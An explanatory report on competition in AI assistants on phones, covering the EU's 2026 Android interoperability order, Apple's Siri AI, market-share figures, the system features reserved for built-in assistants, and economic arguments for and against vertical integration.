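# Does control of the device give a company an unfair edge in AI services?

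## Phones, operating systems and AI assistants: who controls what

An AI assistant is a service that answers requests in ordinary language and can act in other apps for the user, for example by sending a message or booking a taxi. Most assistants use a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text from vast amounts of existing text. Assistants include ChatGPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Grok (xAI), Gemini (Google) and Siri (Apple).

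Every app on a phone depends on the operating system, the software that runs the device and controls what other software can do, such as listen while the screen is off or press buttons inside another app. Apple's iOS and Google's Android run almost every smartphone. Both companies also offer AI assistants, so they compete with firms whose phone apps can do only what Apple or Google allows. Economists, regulators and the companies themselves disagree about whether this gives the two an unfair edge. A "platform owner" is any company that controls a device's operating system, whether or not it makes the device.

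In this dispute, "hardware" means the devices that consumers buy, especially phones. The data-centre chips that companies use to train and run AI models are also hardware, but they come from other suppliers and raise separate competition questions.

### Four layers

Four layers lie between a phone's user and an assistant's answer: the device, the operating system, the assistant and the AI model underneath. The last two are easy to confuse. The model turns a request into an answer or a plan of action. The assistant is the product around the model, including the voice, the button that starts it, the permission to read a calendar and the record of past conversations. One model can serve several assistants, and a company can change the model behind an assistant without changing the button or the voice.

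| Company | Phone | Operating system | Assistant | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | iPhone | iOS | Siri | Its own, with Google's Gemini as the base |
| Google | Pixel | Android | Gemini | Gemini |
| Samsung | Galaxy | Google's Android | Google's Gemini, beside Samsung's own software | Google's, for Gemini |
| OpenAI | None | None | ChatGPT | GPT |
| Anthropic | None | None | Claude | Claude |
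| xAI | None | None | Grok | Grok |

Apple controls the first three layers on the iPhone. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced Siri AI, a rebuilt assistant that draws on the user's messages, emails and photos, answers questions about what is on the screen and carries out tasks across apps. It was released to the public with iOS 27, which Apple scheduled for 14 September, according to Engadget's *iOS 27 with Siri AI will be available on September 14* (2026). The launch plan left out China and, in the European Union, the iPhone and iPad. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), Apple blames EU rules for the European gap. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, responded that Apple had simply asked for an exemption from those rules for at least 18 months, Il Sole 24 Ore reported.

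Apple is less self-sufficient at the fourth layer because it bases its newest models on Gemini, under an agreement that it and Google jointly announced in January (Google, 2026). But Siri is a different product from the Gemini app. Bloomberg Government's *Apple Downplays Concerns Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy* (2026) quotes Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, as saying that "we use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers".

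On Android, Google controls the operating system, the assistant and the model, while other firms make most of the phones. Samsung, the largest of them, decides what a Galaxy phone looks like, what it costs and which extra apps come with it.

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have AI models and assistants but no phone or phone operating system. They reach phone users mainly through apps, which people download from stores run by Apple and Google. OpenAI has slightly more access on the iPhone because the new Siri app lets users switch to ChatGPT, as Mendes (2026) describes in *Siri AI app lets users easily switch between Siri and ChatGPT*. Apple may also let users replace Siri AI with another company's assistant. AppleInsider's *Siri AI is built to be replaceable by Claude or ChatGPT* (2026) reported in September that test versions of iOS 27 contain code for this. The code is evidence that Apple is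 preparing the feature, but Apple can still drop it.

### The terms of the dispute

*Vertical integration* is one company's ownership of two or more linked layers, as when Apple makes the iPhone, iOS and Siri. These layers are also *complements*, products that are worth more when used together. An assistant that can look up a flight number in the phone's email is more useful than one that cannot, and it makes the phone worth more to its buyer. A company that owns both products gains whenever one improves the other, but it can also use its control of one to win customers for the other. The dispute is about how to tell these two advantages apart.

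*Tying* means supplying one product only to buyers who also take another. The standard example is Google's licence terms for Android phones, which required phone makers that wanted the Play Store, Google's app shop, to install its search app and Chrome browser as well. In *Google Android* (2 July 2026), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the finding that these terms formed part of an abuse of a dominant position. The buyer in that case was the phone maker. People who bought the phones paid no separate price for the extra apps and may never have known about the condition.

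*Bundling* is broader than tying. It means supplying products together, whether or not people can also get them separately. An Android phone with Gemini preinstalled is a bundle, even though an iPhone owner can download the Gemini app on its own.

A *default* is the option used unless the user changes it. Apple's new Siri app opens with Siri, and a person who wants ChatGPT has to choose it. Several apps of one kind can come pre-installed on a phone, but only one responds by default. A default does not literally lock anyone out, but it influences choices because people tend to stay with what they already have, which economists call status quo bias. The Court of Justice of the European Union accepted the finding that this bias favours pre-installed apps.

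*Interoperability* is the ability of another company's product to work with a system's features. If an Android user can tell Claude to write and send an email through her usual mail app, Claude interoperates with the phone in that respect. It may not work with other features, which is why regulators specify interoperability feature by feature. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 sets fixed duties for very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. One duty is to let other companies use the same operating-system features as the gatekeeper's own services. On 16 July 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, issued a binding order specifying what this duty means for assistants on Android. Its *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) summarises the order.

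*Self-preferencing* is when a platform owner treats its own service better than rival services on its platform. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a question-and-answer page on the Android order, Android's always-on detection of a spoken wake word has worked for Google's assistants, through "Hey Google", but not for assistants that users install themselves. The DMA also uses the idea in a narrower sense, for rankings. A week after the Android order, the Commission fined Google €460 million for favouring its own services in search results (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026).

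*Foreclosure* means denying rivals access to customers or inputs, wholly or partly, so that they compete less effectively. A platform owner that barred ChatGPT from its app store would foreclose it wholly on that platform. One that admitted the app but withheld the functions that make an assistant useful would foreclose it partly. In *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* (2026), Scott Morton, an economist at the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds this kind of partial foreclosure on Android. She describes it as substantial but "not absolute", because a user can still install a rival assistant as an ordinary app, though she says this takes some technical skill. Downloading an app takes very little skill, so her case depends mainly on what the app cannot do once installed.

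Complaints often mention self-preferencing and foreclosure together, but self-preferencing is conduct and foreclosure is an effect. A platform owner might favour its own assistant in some small way that takes hardly any users from its rivals, so evidence is needed to show whether the favouring does real damage.

### How many people each system reaches

Estimates of Apple's and Google's size in the phone market vary because some count phones in use and others count phones sold last quarter. MobiLoud's *Android vs iOS Market Share* (2026) collects figures for phones in use from StatCounter, a firm that measures web traffic. Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights* (2026) gives sales figures.

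| Region and measure | Android | iOS | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, web traffic, January–September 2026 | 68.5% | 31.3% | MobiLoud, from StatCounter |
| World, phones sold, July–September 2026 | 74% | 21% | Counterpoint Research |
| United States, web traffic, January–September 2026 | 40.1% | 59.8% | MobiLoud, from StatCounter |
| United States, phones sold, July–September 2026 | 46% | 54% | Counterpoint Research |
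| Europe, web traffic, January–September 2026 | 60.8% | 39.0% | MobiLoud, from StatCounter |
| EU, mobile users | About 60% | Not given | European Commission |

For assistants, usage figures matter more than sales figures, since people keep a phone for years and can open an assistant at any time. Sales also vary with Apple's launch dates. The iPhone took 69% of American sales in the last quarter of 2025, just after the autumn launch, and 51% in the second quarter of 2026. Web traffic figures, however, give more weight to people who browse more. StatCounter's figure for Europe also includes countries outside the EU, among them the United Kingdom, where the two systems have nearly equal shares. That figure is still close to the Commission's figure for the EU alone.

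Apple's iOS accounted for 39.0% of mobile traffic in Europe in the first nine months of 2026, up from 35.4% in 2025. Its worldwide share is the highest StatCounter has recorded for any year since 2009.

Apple's and Google's assistants reach fewer people than their phone systems do. Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so many iPhones in use cannot run it. Android's worldwide share includes phones in mainland China, which come without Google's apps. Huawei's HarmonyOS, the only sizeable alternative to iOS and Android, had 22% of phone sales in China and 5% worldwide in the third quarter of 2026.

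Neither Apple nor Google supplies anywhere near all the phones in the United States or Europe. But people generally use one phone at a time, which economists call *single-homing*. A rival that wants to serve an iPhone owner on her phone has to do it through iOS, however many other people use Android. Building on this point, Scott Morton argues that the relevant bottleneck is access to each user's device, and that Apple's share of all devices matters less.

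### Why Android matters to the question

Control of a phone's operating system can give a company much of the same advantage in AI services as making the phone. For this reason, the Commission directed its order of July 2026 at Google and not at Samsung, even though Google's Pixel phones account for only 2.0% of the world's mobile traffic, against 20.2% for Samsung and 9.7% for the Chinese maker Xiaomi.

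Google shaped phones made by other companies partly through its licences, as the Android judgment describes. Besides the condition about Search and Chrome, makers that wanted Google's apps had to promise not to sell any device running a version of Android that Google had not approved. A maker could have sold phones running its own unapproved version, but it would have lost the Play Store on all its devices.

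The operating system also gives its developer control, because it determines which functions each app may use, on a Xiaomi phone as well as on a Pixel. The European Commission states that Gemini has deep access to key Android features that user-installed assistants cannot reach. The Commission's order therefore covers Android phones from every manufacturer, and it requires Google to do the engineering work without passing it on to the phone makers. Google has until 1 August 2027 to make most of the changes.

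Google nevertheless has less control over Android phones than Apple has over iPhones. Android phone makers may install other apps, choose which ones are the defaults and sell those positions, and the Commission's order lets them continue. They also affect when a new version of Android reaches their customers. In September 2026, 39.8% of Android phones on the web ran an operating system version released in 2025 or later, compared with 77.3% of iPhones. An AI company that wants a built-in place on Android phones can negotiate with Samsung, Xiaomi and others, but on the iPhone it can negotiate only with Apple. What a phone maker can offer depends on how much of the system Google keeps for itself.

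### The two positions

Critics of platform owners argue that a company can give its own assistant abilities that no downloaded rival can match, so people choose it for its access rather than its quality. Rivals then lose the users whose requests would have helped them improve, and the market may settle on the platform owner's assistant before any court can act. Scott Morton makes this argument about Google and compares its conduct with how it built its search monopoly.

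Defenders of integration reply that an assistant works better, and more safely, when one company designs both it and the system it runs on. They add that good rival assistants make a phone more attractive, so a platform owner that made them work worse would lower the value of its own product. They also point out that anyone who prefers ChatGPT or Claude can download it in a minute.

The disagreement is about three factual questions. The first is whether buyers would leave a platform that treated rival assistants badly, or would stay because changing phones is a nuisance and the other large platform owner also has its own assistant to favour. The second is how much defaults and built-in access, rather than quality, determine which assistant people use. The third is whether platform owners can safely give rivals the same access. An assistant that can read messages and make purchases could do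 serious harm if an attacker took control of it, and Apple gives this as its reason for refusing the access that EU regulators want. Its critics reply that a platform owner can set safety standards for other companies without reserving the access for itself.

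## What a built-in assistant can do that a downloaded app cannot

Suppose a driver says to her phone, "Order my usual from the restaurant." The assistant has to start when she speaks (invocation), work out which restaurant and dish she means (context), place the order in a delivery app (actions), and get enough processor time and memory from the phone to finish the job (resources). The European Commission used a similar request as an example when it examined Android in 2026, and it sorted the features an assistant needs into these four categories. Its July order covers 11 features.

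| Step | Feature | Google's own version |
|---|---|---|
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Circle to Search, Gemini |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word | "Hey Google" |
| Context | Central access to data that apps store on the phone | AppSearch |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Magic Cue |
| Context | Ambient data | Live microphone, camera, screen and speaker streams |
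| Actions | Structured integration with apps | App Functions |
| Actions | Screen automation | Computer Control |
| Actions | System integration | Gemini's control of settings such as Bluetooth |
| Resources | On-device models that come with the system | Gemini Nano |
| Resources | Running one's own on-device models | AICore |
| Resources | Background execution | Persistent running for Google's apps |

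*Keeping the Gate* (2026), a Wolters Kluwer legal commentary on the order, lists twelve features because it counts access to Google's own apps separately. In September 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, asked the EU's General Court to annul the order, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation.

Supporters and opponents of the order agree on much of the technical description. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which argued against the measures in its comments to the Commission, also lists the reserved wake word, the database tied to the default assistant and AICore's preferential use of memory as parts of Google's integration. ICLE regards them as a legitimate way for Google to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic.

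### Being summoned

A driver needs her hands for the wheel, so she depends on a wake word such as "Hey Google" to start the assistant. Running speech detection on the main processor all day would drain the battery, so Android uses a digital signal processor (DSP), a low-power chip that handles sound. A small program on the DSP checks incoming sound for anything resembling the wake word, even when the display is off. It runs in an isolated process with no network connection, and no audio can leave that process until the program finds a possible match. A stronger program on the main processor then confirms the match before the assistant starts.

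Nibeaudeau (2026) develops the Android app for Home Assistant, smart-home software with its own voice assistant. In *A big win for Android interoperability*, he describes the community's three-year effort to add the wake word "Okay Nabu". Android gave only Google and the phone's manufacturer access to the DSP, so the developers ran detection on the main processor, which raised battery use from roughly 1% to 15%. The app also needed constant microphone access, which kept Android's green recording light on. Detection stopped after every restart unless the user made Home Assistant the default assistant, which meant giving up Gemini.

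These are one small team's figures for its own app, and Nibeaudeau had pressed the Commission to act. But Android closed the chip to every outside developer, so even a larger company with a better program would have had to use the main processor. A deal with a phone manufacturer could have avoided this, but only on that manufacturer's phones.

Assistants will still have limited room on the chip after it is opened to them. DSPs save power partly by having little memory, according to Wolters Kluwer's *All for One, and One for None*, which analyzes the April draft of the order. The draft accepted that the chip's capabilities may limit how many wake words a phone can detect at once, and it set no minimum. The final order gives Google until August 2028 to let several assistants' wake words work at the same time.

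Once the driver has parked, she can press and hold the home button, or the navigation handle at the bottom of the screen. Android reserved this gesture for Gemini and for Circle to Search, Google's tool for searching anything on the screen by drawing round it. The service it opens receives the contents of the screen and can display its answer on top of them, so if a restaurant's page is open, she doesn't have to name the restaurant. If she opens a rival app from its icon, it doesn't receive the screen's contents, so she has to type the information or paste in a screenshot.

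### Finding out what "my usual" means

The driver's past orders are stored in the delivery app, so the assistant needs a way to read them. Android provides AppSearch, a central index on the phone where apps can add data to share. If the delivery app has added its order history, an assistant can find the dish with one search, without a separate connection to each app. The search is fast and works offline.

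Google gave only the default assistant access to AppSearch, and only one app can hold that role at a time, so an assistant installed alongside Gemini could not search the index. The user could give the role to the rival, but Gemini would then lose it, and Nibeaudeau says the user would also lose the calls and messages that go through the default assistant. The rule applies to every company but favours Google, because Gemini is becoming the default on many phones as Google phases out its older assistant. The July order forbids Google from making access to any of the 11 features depend on the default role.

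Much of the data useful to an assistant comes from Google's own apps. Scott Morton names Gmail, Maps, Drive and Calendar as likely sources. A rival without access to them might place the restaurant order correctly but send the food to an address that the user's calendar shows she has left.

The Commission uses the term "context-aware intelligence" for help that the user has not requested. Google's version, Magic Cue, can show a flight number from the user's email when her partner asks about it in a message. Such a service needs continuous information from the screen and sensors, a model to interpret it, and a place to display the suggestion. A company that lacks any of the three cannot offer the service, so the order covers them together.

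"Ambient data" means the live streams from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers. An assistant can use them to recognise a sound or guide the user through something on her screen. The order gives rivals these streams on the same terms as Google, including the same rules on user consent. Part of the difficulty is technical. According to Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the draft, Android has allowed only one app at a time to capture sound from the microphone with minimal delay, so assistants that listen at the same time will compete for that access.

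### Placing the order

Android has two ways for an assistant to operate another app. One is App Functions, where the app's developer publishes a list of actions that an assistant can request, such as sending a message or scheduling a meeting. If a delivery app offers "repeat an order", for example, the assistant chooses that action and supplies the details, and the app does the rest. This is dependable because the developer has defined each action in advance, but it fails if the developer hasn't published a suitable one.

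Computer Control does not depend on the app's developer. It opens the delivery app in a separate virtual window, where the assistant reads the screen and taps and types as a person would to select the dish and fill in the delivery details. Meanwhile, the user can do something else on the phone. The Commission gives the example of an assistant that opens a shopping-list app, reads the list, and orders each item in a supermarket's app.

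Scott Morton reports that in the first half of 2026 Google reserved both methods for Gemini. A downloaded rival could tell the driver what to order, or perhaps open the delivery app, but she would have to finish the order herself, even if the rival had a better model.

The order also requires Google to open its Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Maps, YouTube, Messages and Phone apps to rivals through App Functions or similar channels. The April draft had also included Google Photos.

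The last feature in this group, system integration, covers the phone's settings and whatever is playing on it. An assistant could use it to pause the driver's music while it reads her order back, or to turn on do-not-disturb. Under the order, Google may require rivals to pass a certification process before they use the central index, context-aware intelligence or any of the three action features.

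### Running with enough computing power

Most of the heavy computing for an assistant takes place in data centres, where the phone's operating system has little effect. OpenAI's servers can answer Android users as well as they answer anyone else. But some work is better done on the phone, because a local model responds faster, works without a connection and keeps personal data off the internet. Google's local model, Gemini Nano, can summarise text, proofread and recognise speech. It is hosted by AICore, which is part of Android.

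Accounts differ on how much of this Google withheld. Scott Morton writes that Google reserves AICore for its own services, while the Commission states that other companies could already use Gemini Nano and that the order adds a guarantee of equal performance. Both can be true if other apps could use Google's model but could not run their own models on the same terms. *Keeping the Gate* supports this reading. The April draft would have let rivals use the same privileged system interfaces as AICore, which implies that rivals lacked that access. The final order requires access to the same functions but exempts those that only internal parts of the operating system can use.

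Gemini Nano is a poor substitute for a company's own model. If Anthropic used it, for example, the quality of part of its product would depend on a competitor. The restriction also affects the earlier steps, because Magic Cue relies on local models, according to a news report quoted in Daring Fireball's *The European Commission Ruled Months Ago That Google’s Integration of Gemini* (2026).

Android also limits the processor time, memory and battery an app can use when it is not on the screen, which stops a badly written game from draining the phone. The same limits could stop an assistant halfway through ordering food. ICLE notes that Google's contracts require phone makers to let Google's own apps keep running in the background. The order requires transparent rules that apply to everyone's apps.

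Even under equal rules, a rival's AI service may run more slowly than Google's. Computing research cited in Wolters Kluwer's analysis of the draft found that when several AI tasks share one chip, those with lower priority slow down disproportionately. A regulator would find it hard to tell from outside whether a rival was slow because the chip was busy or because Google's software had given it lower priority.

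### What Siri can reach on the iPhone

Siri AI uses an index of what is on the phone for the context step. In Engadget's *iOS 27 preview*, typing the name of a television series into Siri brought up the episode the reviewer had last watched on the streaming app Crunchyroll. The preview says Siri AI can do this because it is part of the iPhone, and that Claude and ChatGPT cannot. The index can take several days to build after the user installs iOS 27, and the user can exclude any app.

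The built-in assistant also had gaps. In the same preview, Siri AI found delivery messages in Apple's Mail app but not in Gmail. In July, *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) reported that the third test version of iOS 27 let Siri AI draw on other companies' apps.

Apple described what rival assistants lack at the action step when it explained why it withheld Siri AI from iPhones in the EU. It says the DMA would oblige it to give other assistants direct access to private data and control over other apps, including the ability to send messages, make purchases and open files. This is good evidence that downloaded assistants do not have this access now, since Apple has no reason to exaggerate how closed its system is.

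ChatGPT has had a limited place inside Siri since 2024. When Siri cannot handle a question, it offers to pass it to ChatGPT, and users can also ask for ChatGPT by name, as MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) explains. OpenAI therefore gets some of the benefit of the first step, because users can reach ChatGPT by speaking to Siri. However, ChatGPT does not have access to the index that Siri AI uses for the second step, so the driver could ask it to recommend a restaurant but not to repeat last week's order.

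Press reports in the first half of 2026 suggested that Apple would extend this arrangement, which it calls Extensions, to other companies. MacRumors, citing Bloomberg, reported in March that Siri would let people send questions to Claude or Gemini if they had the app installed. In May, Bloomberg's *Apple to Let Users Choose Rival AI Models Across iOS 27 Features* (2026) reported that users would also be able to choose among outside models for writing text and making images.

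Apple has not announced any of this. It left Extensions out of its keynote in June, although the test software contained the code. The Next Web's *Why Apple built a third-party AI system for Siri* speculates that the reasons include the dispute with the EU and a threatened lawsuit from OpenAI. None of the headlines in Apple's news list up to 13 November mentions opening Siri to another assistant.

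The code in the released version of iOS 27 has two mechanisms for using other companies' AI in Siri. One, called Model Delegation, would let Claude appear in Siri in the same way as ChatGPT, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026). The other would let an app replace the model on Apple's servers that Siri AI uses, as Nicolas (2026) reports in *Siri-Unterbau*. This would be a much larger change, because Siri would keep its button and its access to the phone while another company's model did the reasoning, whereas an extension only receives questions that Siri passes on. Nicolas adds that outside developers could not use either mechanism in mid-September, so ChatGPT was the only outside assistant in Siri when iOS 27 was released.

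### Limits on every app and limits on rivals

Some of these restrictions apply to all downloaded apps, not just AI assistants. iOS and Android run each app in a sandbox, which stops it from reading another app's files or pressing its buttons. This prevents a malicious app from reading the user's messages, but it also prevents a downloaded assistant from looking inside the delivery app.

The competition question arises where the platform owner has made an exception for its own assistant. Computer Control is the clearest case on Android, because only Google's services could use this approved way through the sandbox. Siri's index is another such exception on the iPhone. AppSearch is a mixed case. Gemini can search only what apps have chosen to share there, so a delivery app that shares nothing keeps its records out of both Gemini's and rivals' searches. But if the app does share its records,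 the default-assistant rule lets only one assistant access them.

Home Assistant's trouble with the wake word shows how a general rule and a special exception can together put a rival at a disadvantage. Android shows a green light whenever an app is recording, and Nibeaudeau thinks that is the right design. He objects that Google kept the DSP for itself, which forced his app to record continuously. The restriction made the app worse for the battery and also less private, because users had to trust it for the protection that the isolated process on the DSP provides.

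### Where a downloaded app does as well

For many requests, the platform owner's assistant has no special advantage. A person who wants to draft a letter, check a contract or ask a question about history can open ChatGPT or Claude and type, and the answer depends on the company's model and servers. Rivals can also get some personal data without going through the phone. If a user links her email account to an assistant, the assistant's servers can collect messages directly from the email provider's servers. This works only where the provider allows it, and it doesn't reach data stored only on the phone.

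ICLE argues that most use of AI is still of this sort. It cites figures showing that Gemini had about 813 million desktop sessions and 369 million mobile sessions in October 2025. It also reports that ChatGPT had roughly 70% of chatbot use in the EU in April 2026, even though Google had the built-in position on most European phones. The ChatGPT figure comes from StatCounter, which measures web traffic, a poor guide to requests that people speak to a phone.

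ICLE's figures are good evidence that people will seek out a rival assistant for writing and research, but weaker evidence about tasks like the driver's order, which downloaded assistants could not complete on Android at the time, even if users wanted them to.

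## The case that integration is efficient and exclusion does not pay

In the first half of 2026, Gemini could finish the driver's food order on an Android phone and a downloaded rival assistant could not. Critics see a company using its phone system to win customers for its AI. Defenders doubt that the company would gain from this. They argue that a phone is worth more with the best assistants than with one mediocre one, and that whoever sells the phone can charge for the difference. On this reasoning, a platform owner loses money when it turns away a good rival. If it still builds its own assistant deep into the system, the likely reason is that users get a better product.

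### The single monopoly profit argument

The argument began as a criticism of how American courts ruled on tying. IBM, for example, leased its punch-card machines only to customers who also bought its cards, and in 1936 the Supreme Court treated this as an attempt to use a monopoly in machines to create another in cards.

Director and Levi (1956) argued in *Law and the Future* that even a seller with complete monopoly power "cannot both get the advantage of such power and impose additional coercive restrictions". A monopolist already charges as much as its customers will bear, so if it also makes them accept a condition they dislike, it has to lower the price.

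Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, credit Ward Bowman with the classic 1957 statement of this argument. In Bowman's example, people who need both nuts and bolts care about the combined price, so a bolt monopolist that also monopolizes nuts cannot raise the total. Robert Bork wrote in 1978 that "vertically related monopolies can take only one monopoly profit". Richard Posner, as a judge, added in 1986 that a monopolist usually wants competition among its suppliers because it keeps the monopolist's costs down.

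Applied to a phone and an assistant, the argument needs these premises:

1. People use the two together, so they look at the value and the price of the pair.
2. The phone's seller already charges as much as buyers will pay, and no regulator caps the price.
3. When a better assistant makes the pair worth more, the seller can collect the gain, either by raising the phone's price or by charging the assistant's supplier for access.
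4. Shutting rivals out today does not protect the phone monopoly tomorrow.

If all four hold, the seller profits most when buyers get the assistant with the greatest value over its cost, whoever makes it.

Suppose a phone costs $300 to make and buyers value it at $600. They value the phone company's own assistant at $30 and a rival's at $50. Each assistant costs $10 to supply.

| Per buyer | Rival shut out | Rival admitted, sold at cost |
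|---|---|---|
| Value of phone and assistant | $630 | $650 |
| Paid to the rival | $0 | $10 |
| Highest price for the phone | $630 | $640 |
| Phone company's costs | $310 | $300 |
| Phone company's profit | $320 | $340 |

Excluding the rival assistant loses the company $20 per buyer, which is the difference in quality between the two. If the company's own assistant were better, buyers would choose it anyway, and banning the rival would gain the company nothing.

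The rival might charge more than cost. It can charge at most $30, because buyers could instead get the company's own assistant for $10 and be $20 better off. At $30 the phone sells for $620 and the company earns $320, the same as if it had excluded the rival. A powerful rival therefore weakens the company's reason to open the phone, but doesn't give the company a reason to close it.

Defenders of integration stress that the example assumes a monopoly, the worst case for buyers, whereas Apple and Google compete with each other. If a monopolist has nothing to gain from exclusion, a company whose customers can leave should have even less reason to exclude rivals, though how readily customers leave is an empirical question.

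### Why companies tie products anyway

IBM did require customers to use its own cards, so the argument has to explain why a sensible company would do that. Peltzman (2019), in *If One Monopoly Is Good for the Firm, Are Two Always Better*, works through Director's answer. In the example, each customer processes 1 − *p* cards an hour when a card costs *p* dollars, and machines and cards cost nothing to make. IBM earns the most by renting the machine for 50 cents an hour and giving the cards away. If it charges 25 cents a card, customers process fewer cards, and its total income from rent and cards falls to about 47 cents an hour per customer.

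Now suppose half the customers process twice as many cards at any price, and IBM cannot tell in advance which ones they are. A single rental price earns at most $1.00 from each pair of one light and one heavy user. Renting the machine for about 28 cents and selling the cards at 25 cents earns $1.125. The cards act as a meter, so heavy users, who value the machine most, pay more. Director and Levi concluded that such ties were mostly a way of charging different customers different prices, and did not extend a monopoly into a new market.

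A platform owner could meter in the same way, by selling a cheap phone and charging for its assistant by use. That would give it a reason to exclude rivals, since heavy users could otherwise avoid the charge by switching to a cheaper assistant. It is unclear whether users as a group would lose from this, because light users would pay less. The explanation fits poorly where the owner's assistant is free, because heavy users then pay no more than light users.

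### The platform owner as steward

Farrell, an economist, and Weiser, a lawyer, restate the Chicago argument more broadly as "internalizing complementary efficiencies", or ICE. They argue that when other companies' products benefit or harm a platform's users, the platform's owner gains or loses too, through its own sales.

Their example is a games console. The games are worth $100 to each console owner if game makers compete, but only $70 if there is a single supplier. A console company that monopolised games and earned $20 per user from them would have to charge $30 less for the console, so it would do better to leave games to others. But if the company could raise the value of the games to $105 by joining the competition, it should do so even if it only broke even on them, because it could charge $5 more for the console.

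Under ICE, a platform owner benefits from excluding some rivals when buyers cannot judge quality and careless suppliers spoil the market. ICE is also consistent with unequal treatment. Farrell and Weiser expect an integrated owner to share more with its own developers than with outsiders, even when it sincerely wants to cooperate. They also expect it to work harder on its own applications, because it recovers part of their value through platform sales.

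Analysts at CERRE, a Brussels think tank, accept much of this. Its *Mandating Openness in Regulated Markets* (2026) argues that platforms tend to choose the degree of openness that makes the whole system most attractive, and may use openness to stand out from competitors. Apple's conduct is partly consistent with that. While Siri was weak, Apple let it pass questions to ChatGPT, and it later built its new models on Google's. Google's decision to reserve screen automation for Gemini is harder to reconcile with ICE. A defender has to show that the engineering work or risk to users from opening the feature would have outweighed what better assistants would have added to Android.

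Farrell and Weiser list eight exceptions to ICE, situations in which a platform monopolist may close its platform even though openness would be more efficient.

| Exception | Why the owner may still exclude |
|---|---|
| Regulated platform price ("Baxter's Law") | It cannot collect the gain through the platform, so it looks for profit in applications |
| Price discrimination | Control of applications lets it charge keen customers more |
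| Potential competition | An application, or the company behind it, may grow into a rival platform |
| Bargaining problems | The two sides fail to agree, or inventors expect bad terms and do not invent |
| Incompetent incumbents | Managers misjudge which policy earns most |
| Option value | An owner that opens now may face legal trouble if it closes later |
| Regulatory strategy | Opening one feature may bring a duty to open others |
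| Incomplete complementarity | People also use the application without the platform |

They see no matching list of reasons why a monopolist would open its platform too far, so its mistakes should mostly be in keeping the platform too closed. Their example of incompetence is Apple, which refused in the early 1980s to license its operating system to other computer makers and lost the chance to lead the market.

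Two of the exceptions support the defenders' case, because regulation causes them. Suppose a company can earn $10 per customer by keeping applications to itself, while opening its platform will be worth either $6 or $12 per customer, with equal odds. If the company is free to change its mind, it opens the platform, learns which value is right, and closes it again only if the value is $6. If the law would punish it for closing, opening is worth $9 on average, less than the $10 it earns by staying closed, so it never opens.

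A company may also exclude a harmless product because it fears the precedent. The 2002 draft of Farrell and Weiser's *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies* describes the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone to keep out background noise. AT&T fought it, perhaps knowing it was harmless, because it feared what it would have to allow next. Apple gives a similar reason for withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU. It objects to the access it would then owe to other assistants.

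### What integration gives users

Besides arguing that a platform owner has no motive to exclude rivals, defenders of integration argue that joint ownership can make the phone and its assistant cheaper and better.

The oldest reason to think integration is efficient is that it removes the double margin, which the French economist Augustin Cournot described in 1838. In a simple example, a device is useless without one particular assistant, neither costs anything to make, and 120 − *P* people buy the pair at a total price of *P* dollars. When separate companies sell them, each charges $40, so the pair costs $80 and 40 people buy. Each company ignores how its high price reduces the other's sales. A single owner takes this into account and charges $60 for the pair, so buyers pay less, 60 people buy, and total profit rises from $3,200 to $3,600.

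This saving exists only if both sellers charge well above cost. If several assistants compete closely on price, or are free to users, there is little second margin to remove. The saving matters more one layer down, where an assistant's maker pays for someone else's model. Google pays no outside supplier when Gemini runs on a Gemini model. Two companies can also avoid the double margin by contract, for instance with a fixed annual fee instead of a charge for each request, so the saving is as much a reason for close cooperation as for ownership.

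Joint design is a stronger reason on a phone. The wake word, for example, depends on the chip, the detection program and the operating system together, so a change to one may require changes to the others. Farrell and Weiser point out that innovation slows when it depends on an interface that many companies share, and that a platform owner working closely with an application's developer can move faster. Palm, which made the first successful handheld organiser, launched it as an integrated product and split its software from its hardware only later. *The Economic Rationale for Vertical Integration in Tech* (2021), a consultancy paper by Copenhagen Economics, treats the joint design of hardware, software and services as a main source of efficiency in the industry. It warns that blanket rules on pre-installed apps, access and interoperability could reduce it.

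Lawyers and economists may undervalue the technical benefits of integration. Yoo (2021), in *Conway's Law, the Mirroring Hypothesis, and the Importance of Technological Considerations*, argues that debates about prices and contracting costs have largely displaced the technical questions that once dominated the study of integration. Conway's law is the observation that a system's design tends to copy the lines of communication in the organisation that built it. A chip team and a model team in one company can change the boundary between their work in a meeting, while two companies may need a new contract.

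Integration can also improve privacy, because a model that runs on the phone keeps personal data there. Such a model has to fit the phone's memory and chip, and a company that designs both the model and the phone can plan for that from the start. But the protection comes from processing the data on the phone, so a rival's model would protect it just as well if the operating system let it run there. Home Assistant's experience with the wake word shows that reserving access for the company's own assistant can leave users of other assistants with less privacy.

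Integration also settles who is responsible when something goes wrong. If an assistant sends dinner to the wrong house, the fault may lie with the delivery app, the assistant, the model or the operating system, and the customer will probably blame the phone. A company that supplies most of these parts can find the fault and has its reputation at stake. Farrell and Weiser cite *United States v. Jerrold Electronics* (1960), in which a federal court gave a supplier of cable-television equipment some leeway to bundle its products while the technology was new. Assistants that act in other apps are similarly new, but this reasoning supports bundling at launch more than it supports permanently reserving access for the company's own assistant.

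### A formal model of AI developers and deployers

Whether these gains outweigh the loss of choice depends on the circumstances. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how. It studies a developer that sells access to an AI model and a "deployer" that adapts the AI model into a product for users. The paper is not about phones, but Siri, which runs on models based on Gemini, has roughly this relationship with Google.

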